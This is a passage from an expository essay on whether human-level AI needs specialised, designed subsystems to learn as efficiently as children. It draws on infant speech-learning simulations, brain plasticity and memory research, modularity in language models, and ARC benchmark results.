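2. A decoder learns to predict which kind of sound comes next.
3. A dictionary stores sequences that the decoder has come to predict reliably, which are often words.

Each model was trained on its child's recordings in order of the child's age. A simulated day contained two hours of speech in the early months, rising to eight hours by 14 months. At the end of each day, the model trained again on speech from earlier days, more often from recent ones. The researchers compare this replay to what the brain does with memories during sleep. They also kept the decoder's adjustments small at first, so that it would not start learning words before the encoder had learned a stable set of sounds.

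The first model learned from a child the researchers call Coral. By about 15 months of simulated time, it distinguished 38 of the 39 phonemes (the basic speech sounds) of English, missing only the middle consonant of "measure", which is rare. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted most of its sound at least 15 times. By that standard, the model learned thousands of words in two years, including nearly all of the 649 on a standard checklist that parents use to report which words their children know. The other seven models distinguished 36 to 38 phonemes and also learned words at a pace close to that of the children they learned from.

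Coral's model needed replay to learn words well. It learned them poorly when it processed each day's speech only once, or went over an equivalent amount up to five times. Between 25 and 30 exposures a day were enough, and more made little difference. The amount of speech mattered just as much. With a tenth of Coral's daily speech, the model had learned none of the checklist words by the simulated second birthday. With 30% it had learned 80, and with 70% about nine-tenths as many as with the full recordings.

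The study shows that everyday speech contains enough regularity for a network to discover phonemes and words by prediction and repetition. This weakens the case that a child must be born with a list of possible speech sounds. The models' learning curves were within 22 days of the children's on average, but a good part of that agreement comes from fitting, because the researchers chose the amount of replay, the frequency of updates and the timing of the decoder separately for each child, using that child's vocabulary record. The children's curves are themselves estimates for most of the second year, because after 16 months, parents no longer reported which words their children understood.

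The models' task was also easier than a child's in one way, because the researchers transcribed the household speech and had a computer voice read it back clearly. The models never heard a dishwasher, a television or two people talking at once, so the study does not test whether a learner can cope with noise. Their task was harder in another way, because they had only sound, with no pictures, gestures or reactions from other people. They learned which sequences of sounds are words without learning what any word means, and the researchers have not tested them on grammar.

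Coral's recordings came to about 10 million words a year, or 27,000 a day, more than twice the Denver average. When the researchers halved the daily speech to near that average, the model's total vocabulary fell by about four-fifths. Part of the fall may come from the rule that a model must predict a word 15 times for it to count, and the two studies counted words differently. Still, ordinary children learn to talk on 12,700 words a day, and Tseltal infants learn words while people rarely speak to them. The Princeton models appear to need more speech than many children do, and they are also trained on all of it dozens of times. So even with nearly the same input, some of the difference between the models and children comes from how they learn.

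### Why children speed up

Frank's finding that children learn words faster as they get older may explain some of this difference. Among the 1,841 children, the odds of saying a given word rose in proportion to age raised to a power of about 10.6 to 13.3. With an exponent of 11, a child who is 10% older has nearly three times the odds of saying the word (1.1¹¹ ≈ 2.9), compared with only 10% higher odds if the exponent were 1.

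To see whether machines do the same, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. One test tracked how well a single model predicted each word as training went on. Another compared models fully trained on different amounts of speech, from half a million words upwards. Both tests gave exponents close to 1, while the same method still gave high exponents for the children's records. In other words, each time a model's data doubles, its remaining error falls by about the same share, while children's error falls by a larger share as they get older.

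The models' exponent describes growth with data, while the children's describes growth with age, which brings many other changes. Saying a word is also harder than predicting one, and babies can't say much before they control their tongues and lips. If useful practice at talking begins at 8 months instead of birth, a child's experience doubles between 16 and 24 months instead of increasing by half, and an exponent of 11 falls to about 6.4. If practice begins at 12 months, the exponent is still about 4. A late start can explain much of the acceleration, but not all of it.

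### What might explain the difference

#### A maturing brain

Memory, attention and speed of processing all improve in the first few years. Frank and Zettersten (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, combined many studies and found that children keep getting better at recognising familiar words up to the age of five, and that this improvement is closely linked to the size of their vocabulary. A child who recognises "the dog is chasing the" quickly has more time to work out the next word. But a larger vocabulary could also be the cause of the improvement, since knowing more words makes recognition easier.

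Evidence from deaf people who learned no language in early childhood gives strong reason to doubt that maturation is enough. Those in Mayberry's study had fully mature brains when they began to sign, yet they learned less well than small children do. Experience also seems to produce some changes that look like maturation. In 2007 Jesse Snedeker, Joy Geren and Carissa Shafto studied preschoolers whom American families had adopted from China. The children started English years later than infants do, yet like infants they began with mostly nouns and very short sentences. Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues found that language models, which do not mature, develop ways of representing language during training that appear in adult brains but not in young children's. In any case, maturation is a timetable for the whole brain, and a machine could imitate it by changing its settings during training, as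 the Princeton models did.

#### Learning to learn

Children use the words they know to work out new ones. If someone asks for "the chromium tray, not the red one", a child who knows "red" can guess that "chromium" is a colour. This explanation fits the evidence from late signers much better than maturation does, since late signers who already had a language learned a second one well.

Language models can do something similar by learning from their prompts, but they need a great deal of training first. The BabyLM organisers wanted to give entrants' models tasks using only a prompt, but found that models of this size could not reliably learn from one. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits responsible form only after a network has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than a hundred times what the average Denver child had heard by three. Training first on music, artificial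 grammars or cellular automata has not solved the problem. Beinborn (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, found that it improved text prediction but did not reliably improve the models' grasp of grammar, and that training on more language worked better.

Large models learn to learn to some extent. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three recent systems, including Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten attempts at a board game. But mid-sized models have shown less of this ability. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters on 88 billion tokens of text restricted to what American primary schools teach. Examples in the prompt and further training by reinforcement learning both did little to help these models with mathematics from later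 years, which a child leaving primary school is ready to start learning.

If learning to learn explains the acceleration, then the human advantage is that children acquire this ability from millions of words, while machines learn it from billions. A language model's circuits are specialised subsystems in that each does one kind of work, but nobody designs them, and they form because they help with prediction. The open question is why such circuits form so much earlier in a child.

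#### Senses and company

Sam's footage shows that seeing what people talk about can teach a network what words refer to, which text alone can do only indirectly. There is less evidence that seeing reduces the number of words a network needs. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas found that pictures helped models learn word meanings when they had very little text, but that the benefit mostly disappeared as the amount of text grew. Seeing could therefore help a toddler, who has heard few words, but it cannot be the main reason humans learn language from so few words, because blind children learn language well. Cameras and microphones already give machines the equivalent of a child's specialised eyes and ears.

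The effect of company is harder to assess, because no machine has yet had anything like a child's social life. BabyLM's teacher did not help much, but it could not see what its pupil was looking at or name it at the right moment. The Tseltal evidence suggests that children can learn with little direct attention from adults. They still watch and listen to people, and an inborn interest in faces and voices may help them pick out what is worth learning. Such a drive would be a specialised subsystem of the kind Byrnes and Marblestone describe, which directs learning without doing the reasoning. Nobody has shown that adding one to a language model closes the gap with children.

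#### Replay

Replay has the clearest experimental support, because learning got worse when the researchers reduced it. But it is hard to know how much of this applies to children. With 25 exposures a day, Coral's model had to replay eight hours of speech 24 times every night, for a total of 192 hours. A toddler who sleeps for 12 hours would need to replay the speech 16 times faster than it happened. Recordings from rats show that the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, replays events many times faster than they occurred, but there is no evidence that a child's brain replays a whole day of speech 24 times.

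Repetition also saves less data in text models than the Princeton result might suggest, because its benefits shrink quickly after the first few passes. Those models may have needed so much repetition because an ordinary neural network learns little from hearing something once. A preschooler who repeats "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo is remembering a single experience rather than averaging over many.

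Of these candidates, replay comes closest to requiring a specialised subsystem, because a learner needs somewhere to keep recent experience and a rule for when to revisit it. The subsystem needs no built-in knowledge of language, objects or people. In the Princeton models it consisted of stored recordings and a formula that favoured recent days, and the same code would work on any other kind of data.

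## Whether specialised subsystems must be designed

A brain or machine can acquire a specialised subsystem in three ways. Evolution or an engineer can design it in advance, as the Princeton researchers did when they wrote the rule that chose which days of speech their models replayed. It can form during learning, as the circuits for learning from a prompt do in large language models. Or someone can attach it from outside, for example by giving a trained model a calculator, a file of notes or a program that checks its answers.

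People who use step 4 to argue about AGI usually mean designed subsystems. If human efficiency came from subsystems that form during learning, engineers would not need to design any, but they would still have to find out what makes those subsystems form so quickly.

### How flexible the cortex is

Most of the cortex has six layers and similar kinds of cells connected in similar ways. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of it performs the same basic procedure. If he is right, an area becomes visual because it receives signals from the eyes, and seeing did not require a separately evolved system.

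*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the best-known test of this idea, in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from newborn ferrets' eyes to the relay station that normally passes sounds to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex had patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does. In a later experiment, ferrets rewired on one side learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the normal visual pathway barely affected their ability to detect lights on that side, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely removed it.

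Makin and Krakauer deny that the auditory cortex had acquired a new function. The ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require cells tuned to angles, and the auditory and visual areas already have similar circuits. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, whose circuits are different. But Makin and Krakauer explain the result by proposing that the two sensory areas perform a similar operation on whatever signals arrive. That is evidence against a separately designed learning system for each sense, even if the rest of the cortex is less interchangeable.

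Early brain injuries suggest that the flexibility has limits. Most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities, but they should usually recover well if any brain area could do any job. Some children who lose language areas on the left side of the brain learn to speak normally with the matching areas on the right, but those areas already process some language in healthy people.

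In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to speech, and more strongly to meaningful words and complicated sentences, according to studies reviewed in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It also responds to mental arithmetic, depending on how hard the problem is. People with stronger responses tend to do better on tests of grammar. For both language and arithmetic, the responses are stronger or more specific in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, as one would expect if the young cortex were more flexible. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* notes that such findings challenge the view that only specialised areas can process language.

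Other findings fit inherited specialisation better. A brain area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people, and an area that responds to faces when sighted people see them responds when blind people touch faces. These areas seem to serve the same function in both groups, using input from different senses.

It is also unclear how much the visual cortex contributes to language. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made when reading Braille, but Makin and Krakauer warn that such pulses also affect other areas. They suggest that blindness may only amplify weak signals that everyone's visual cortex receives. Xiao and colleagues reply that amplification alone does not explain why the responses depend on a task's type or difficulty. Even if they are right, blind people still have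 the usual language areas, so these studies cannot show whether visual cortex could learn a language without those areas.

### A reading area that nobody evolved

Reading is a clearer case, because evolution cannot have produced a system for it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until the last two centuries most people could not read. Yet skilled readers have a small area on the underside of the left half of the brain that responds strongly to written words. It is in nearly the same place in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese. Damage there can leave people unable to read but still able to speak and even write. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found that the area responded more strongly to text in people who read better, including people who had learned to read as adults.

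The reading area therefore has its own circuitry and pattern of breakdown, two of the features on Fodor's list, but its function is learned. This weakens a common argument for designed subsystems, which is that human brains are so alike in layout that evolution must have determined each area's function.

Something about the area must still be inherited, or it would not appear in the same place in nearly everyone. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported that brain connections in five-year-olds who could not yet read predicted where the area would be at age eight. Genes apparently lay down the connections, and experience determines how the area uses them. The same region is also active when blind people read Braille, though *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing* cautions that it may be responding to language in general.

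### The hippocampus and the slow cortex

Memory is the best example of a division of labour that evolution designed. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept his intelligence, his vocabulary and most of his older memories, but for the remaining 55 years of his life he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. He could still learn skills. Over three days he became good at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising.

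James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained in 1995 why a brain might need two memory systems. Their theory of complementary learning systems starts from a conflict that affects any learner that updates its beliefs a little at a time:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (observation − old estimate)

No single learning rate preserves both a general pattern and an exception to it. Suppose a learner has found that 90% of birds can fly, and then meets a penguin, which counts as 0. At a rate of 0.5, one penguin cuts its estimate to 45%, which badly distorts the general pattern. At a rate of 0.01, the estimate drops only to 89.1%, but the learner retains almost nothing about the penguin.

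On their theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and stores each experience separately, while the cortex learns slowly. The hippocampus then replays its memories to the cortex, mixed with other experience, so that the cortex can absorb them without losing existing knowledge. In the researchers' simulations, a network trained only on penguins for a while lost some of its knowledge of other animals, but a network trained on penguins mixed with familiar examples did not.

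A fast store could explain how a preschooler remembers a word after a single trip to the zoo, so this is good evidence for a limited version of step 4. It doesn't explain how people learn to reason well in general. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. They could not reliably remember the day's events or manage daily life alone. But they attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and had normal or nearly normal general knowledge. Some of the hippocampus survived, so the cases do not prove that people can learn these things without it.

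The store can also be simple in a machine. DQN, the network that learned Atari games, kept a list of its recent experiences and trained on random samples from it. An engineer had to add the list, but it worked without any built-in knowledge of the games.

### Specialisation that networks learn

People who have a stroke in a language area may lose their speech but still be able to add, compose music and play chess, as Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* points out. Such cases are some of the oldest evidence for specialised systems in the brain. Researchers can now damage language models in similar ways, though their designers did not divide them into parts for language and reasoning.

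Neuroscientists find language areas in a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences with its activity when they read lists of made-up words. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in language models. They found a small set of units that responded selectively to sentences, and switching these off seriously impaired the models' language, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). The method gave mixed results for reasoning.

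Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, got clearer results with a different method. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task they used pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron, or unit, mattered:

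importance = (activity on one problem − activity on the other) × sensitivity of the answer to that activity

A neuron scores highly only if its reaction differs between the problems and affects the answer. The researchers took the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same area of thought, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas.

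To check that the model's performance depended on the neurons, the researchers replaced each neuron's activity with the activity it would have had on the other problem in the pair. They then tested the model on different tasks.

| Neurons disrupted | Average fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Average fall in accuracy on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
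| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models with damaged language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned well, while those with damaged physical reasoning neurons wrote good sentences but reached wrong conclusions. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but not for the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that separate neurons for each kind of reasoning develop with the ability to do the tasks, and are not just a result of the different words in each set of problems.

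Han and colleagues think that training separates these functions because they would otherwise interfere with each other. If arithmetic and grammar used the same neurons, a change that improved arithmetic could make grammar worse. Saving energy cannot be the reason, because training does not penalise a model for using more neurons.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the smallest set of connections that could do each of ten tasks in five models. The sets for grammar and word meaning overlapped little with each other or with those for reasoning and factual knowledge, so the models did not appear to have a single language system. However, the connections for one grammar task were better at other grammar tasks than at reasoning tasks.

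Some parts of a model also seem to serve every language it handles. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), removing a core of parameters that the languages shared, about 1% of the total, broadly disrupted the models' performance. Removing parameters that mattered mainly for one language did more limited damage.

Injuries that affect tasks differently also don't prove that the tasks depend on separate systems. When one injury harms task A more than task B and another does the opposite, psychologists have often inferred separate modules. But David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced this pattern in 1993 by damaging a network that had no separate modules, a result cited in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026). The 2026 paper also found that damaged language models have a different mix of symptoms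 from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The models' organisation may therefore resemble the brain's only broadly.

Still, there is good evidence that networks can specialise without a designer, and it creates a difficulty for step 4. If specialised parts made a learner efficient, these language models should be efficient too, yet models like these train on trillions of tokens. A supporter can reply that children benefit because they have specialised parts from the start, whereas a model has to use data to form them. That reply requires evidence that designed parts reduce the amount of data a learner needs.

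### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models contain parts called experts, which may sound like the subsystems that step 4 describes. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same block of neurons in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with several smaller or similar ones, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token:

1. The token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, x.
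2. A small network called the router gives every expert a score for that token.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. This is called top-k routing.
4. It turns the k scores into weights that add up to 1.
5. Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

If s is an expert's score and E(x) is its output, then

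weight of expert i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^s over the chosen experts)

output = sum of weight × E(x) over the chosen experts.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The layer uses the first two experts, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and doesn't run the other two.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together. Developers don't choose what each expert specialises in, but they usually add a rule that spreads tokens among the experts, because otherwise the router may send most tokens to only a few.

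Despite their name, the experts often don't specialise by subject. When Mistral AI examined Mixtral, a model with eight experts in each layer, it found no obvious experts on subjects such as biology or philosophy. The choice of expert depended more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code. In OLMoE, an open model with 64 smaller experts in each layer, the experts specialised more by subject, and the router chose certain experts more often for code and for scientific papers.

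Han and colleagues note that developers build these models mainly to save computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. It can store as much as other very large models while using about as much computation per token as a much smaller one.

AlKhamissi and colleagues have tried to make experts specialise the way brain networks do. According to Han and colleagues, the resulting models reasoned as well as before and were easier to interpret and control. These benefits are not evidence that specialised experts let a model learn from less data.

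### A brain-like design and what explained its score

A direct way to test designed structure is to remove it and see how much worse the system performs. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a good example because its design attracted a lot of attention. Sapient, a Singapore company, published it in June 2025 and said it was inspired by how the brain works on several timescales. One module was meant to plan slowly while another worked out details quickly. With only 27 million parameters, HRM solved 41% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid.

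ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for its size. But when ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score on the public puzzles was within about five points of HRM's. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of that difference.

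A loop outside the two modules produced much of the performance by feeding each answer back into the model for another attempt. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight attempts instead of one doubled it. The loop mattered mostly in training, since a model trained with many revisions did much better even when it had only one attempt at the test.

The other main cause was the choice of training data. HRM trained on the example grids from the puzzles it was later tested on, though not on the answers to the puzzles themselves. Trained on those examples alone, it still scored 31%. It also identified each puzzle by a label, so it could not attempt a puzzle whose label was not in its training data. HRM was therefore learning a separate solution for each puzzle more than a general way of reasoning.

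Even the loop, which applies one small network repeatedly, may be unnecessary. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes how the Tiny Recursive Model used this loop to match or beat more complex hierarchical designs. mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* then reported the same performance on the public puzzles from a small plain transformer with no loop, trained in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

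Design still made a difference. The transformer's score fell from 44% to 24% when it received each token's place in one long sequence instead of its three-dimensional position. It also fell to 24% without the labels for each puzzle. The useful structure was an assumption that suited grids, much like convolution in vision networks. The plan-and-detail hierarchy, which looked more like a theory of the mind, contributed little.

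### When separate parts save data

The right modules could, for mathematical reasons, save a learner an enormous amount of data. Suppose a number depends on ten dials with ten settings each. A learner that assumes nothing about how the dials combine has to learn 10¹⁰ separate values. But suppose the number is the sum of five parts, each depending on its own pair of dials. A learner with a module for each pair then has only 5 × 10² = 500 values to learn, 20 million times fewer.

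*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general version of this for a simplified model of neural networks. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the input can vary if the network is undivided, but need not grow at all if it is modular. The result holds if the task is a sum of separate parts and each module receives only the small part of the input it needs.

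This is the best theoretical support for step 4, since savings of this size could easily cover the data gap. In practice, though, an ordinary modular network did worse than an undivided one on a task that involved adding up waves, because training did not find the right division. The researchers had to add a procedure before the main training to find each module's proper input, by searching for the inputs that let the network fit the data with the smallest parameters.

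With this procedure, the modular networks needed less data than undivided networks or ordinary modular ones. On a harder version of the task with five parts, the error was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network and 0.39 for the modular network using the new procedure. But the amount of data needed still grew with the size of the input, contrary to the theory.

Modules help a great deal when their boundaries match those of the problem. Supporters of core knowledge can argue that the divisions between objects, agents and places are boundaries of this kind, and that evolution had a very long time to produce modules that fit them. The argument is weaker for general reasoning because, as Fodor emphasised, any fact may be relevant to any other.

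### Adding a bias without adding a part

A network can also get a strong inductive bias without any separate parts. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, began with a program that invents artificial languages and favours those with short definitions. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They used these languages to prepare an ordinary network:

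1. The program invents a language and produces some example strings.
2. A temporary copy of the network trains on a few of them and takes a test on others.
3. The researchers' method adjusts the original network's starting parameters so that a new copy would have learned that language better.
4. The process repeats with another language, for 25,000 rounds.

They then tested the network on 56 languages that it had not been trained on during preparation. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program that searches through explicit rules, while the same network without the preparation needed about ten times as many. The prepared network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian program could take a week. This speed let them train the network on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, and it handled phrases inside phrases better than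 a standard network.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that the network gained only a good starting point, not a lasting preference for simple rules. When they trained it for longer, it began to memorise the examples and got worse at predicting new strings. They also tested it on a language whose strings consist of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network stopped in the right place for strings with up to 38 As but not for longer ones. Training on 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the actual rule, which works at any length.

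The criticism matters to anyone who wants networks to learn exact rules. But even as the critics describe the result, a better starting point can save a network a good deal of data without a new module. The experiment therefore supports the view that learners can inherit a useful bias without a subsystem to contain it. However, human designers supplied the bias, and the network needed thousands of practice languages to absorb it. A tenfold saving on small artificial languages is also much smaller than the data gap.

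### Tools and external memory

Today's AI agents appear to be stronger evidence for the modular view than the networks inside them are. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools. It may have a code interpreter for calculations, a search engine, files for notes and another program to check its work. Engineers designed each of these parts for a purpose.

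On the modular reading, the tools make up for things that a general network does badly. A code interpreter does long calculations without mistakes. A file of notes stores new information, since a finished model's parameters usually don't change as it works. Without such a file, the model is a little like Molaison, in that it has plenty of old knowledge but can't keep anything new once it leaves the prompt. This arrangement resembles LeCun's design, in which separate parts handle memory and planning.

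Combining parts can raise performance considerably. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a system in which three leading language models wrote programs to solve ARC puzzles. A protected environment ran the programs, and other models judged the results. The system solved 94.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, at about $11 per puzzle, and 72.9% in ARC-AGI-2, at about $39 per puzzle.

On the opposite reading, tools are just things that an intelligent system uses. An engineer is more productive with a calculator and a notebook, but they aren't parts of the engineer's brain. The tools are also general, and the model has learned from data when to use them. In the ARC system, the same kind of general model both wrote the programs and judged them. The best language models now solve nearly all ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so outside structure that once gave an advantage can matter less as models improve.

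It can also be hard to tell whether an added part helps because it is specialised. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) removed parts of an agent to measure what each contributed. Splitting the job into stages and giving the model a private scratchpad both helped, while letting it revise failed answers added less than one percentage point. But the experiment could not separate the benefit of the scratchpad from that of more thinking.

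Neither reading helps explain human efficiency, because a model that uses tools has already been trained on trillions of tokens. The case that AGI needs memory is stronger than the case that it needs a calculator. A person without a calculator can still solve unfamiliar problems, but someone who forgets each day's work could not finish a month-long project. A machine that does such work will need some way to keep what it learns.

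An AI system can retain new experience without a designed memory system like the hippocampus. Current agents often manage with ordinary text files. Reading these files can supply the model with a fact or a method, but it does not change the model's parameters in the way that hippocampal replay is thought to change connections in the cortex. Developers could instead keep training the model on its new experience, if they can prevent this from damaging what it learned earlier.

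## Whether a machine must learn as efficiently as a person

Supporters of step 5 usually argue that an AGI must learn as efficiently as a person, and could do so only with specialised subsystems. Brains and trained networks provide little evidence that efficiency requires designed subsystems. Whether an AGI has to be efficient at all is a separate question, which depends partly on what general intelligence means.

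### Range of skill or speed of learning

Many people think of general intelligence as a wide range of skill. On this idea, a machine that could do nearly every kind of mental work would be an AGI, however long it took to train. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, and that the resulting system may be unable to do anything else. He therefore measures skill against what went into it. In a simplified form of his formula, mastering a task adds to a system's score in proportion to

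difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

A task is more difficult the more it differs from what the system has already encountered. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after 40 million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. Chollet said that other definitions of intelligence could be valid in other contexts.

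If general intelligence is a range of skill, a supporter of step 5 has to show that no inefficient learner could ever acquire that range. The argument is much stronger if general intelligence is efficiency, because an inefficient learner then falls short by definition. But Chollet's definition does not favour built-in subsystems, since any knowledge they contain counts as prior knowledge, which is in the denominator of his formula. If infants learn quickly because they are born with ideas about objects and agents, the formula lowers their score to account for those ideas.

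Both definitions have critics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that existing systems can trivially meet a definition based on performance if it is too loose, and that a definition based on acquiring skills can be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue about Chollet's proposal, expresses doubt that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

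The comparison also depends on which learner we measure. A network with random parameters learns slowly, but the trained model can often pick up a new task from its prompt.

### Paying once for slow learning

The practical case against step 5 is that a machine can afford to learn slowly. Developers train a model once, and every copy then has the same skills:

cost per use = cost of training ÷ number of uses + cost of running the model once

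Dwarkesh asks readers to imagine someone who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training such a person would make no sense, because a human life is too short and the person could work on only one project at a time. A model isn't limited by a human lifespan and can work on many projects at once, so the cost of its training can be spread over many uses. If a skill costs $1 billion to train and people use it 10 billion times, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each use.

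By the same formula, this approach fails for skills that people rarely use. If training for a skill costs $10 million and people use it a thousand times in all, each use costs at least $10,000. A system that learns slowly can therefore be profitable in accounting or programming but far too expensive for a procedure that only one factory uses.

Machines can also produce some of their own training data. Dwarkesh describes reinforcement learning as a way of doing this wherever a program can check the answers, because the model's correct attempts become examples to learn from. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

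1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. If the chance is one in a million per attempt, that figure falls to 0.1%. Developers therefore need pretraining and expert examples to make the model good enough to learn from its own practice.

Mathematics suits this method well because a computer can check a formal proof. It has also produced the strongest evidence that a machine can do work of the highest quality without learning as efficiently as a person. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions two later results: OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes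 equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The Riemann hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859. These models had read far more text than any mathematician could, but nobody had already written down the answers.

### Learning a game without instructions

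Solving a hard problem in a familiar field is different from learning something unfamiliar. The best measure of how fast finished models learn unfamiliar things is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but is not told the rules, the goal, or which squares belong to the same object (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

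The score compares how many actions a model takes on each level with how many first-time human players took. To get 100%, a model must finish every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

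R&D World reports that the best model scored 0.50% at launch. The table lists that score and later ones from ARC Prize, Faisal and the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
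| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long, but adds no information about the games. ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup, which is also the fairer way to compare companies. For a comparison with people, the adapted setup seems fairer, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move.

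With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. It found instead that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once the model has learned how a game works.

Cheaper models can do this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model, one graphics card, nine hours and no internet connection. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. The test games do not change its parameters.

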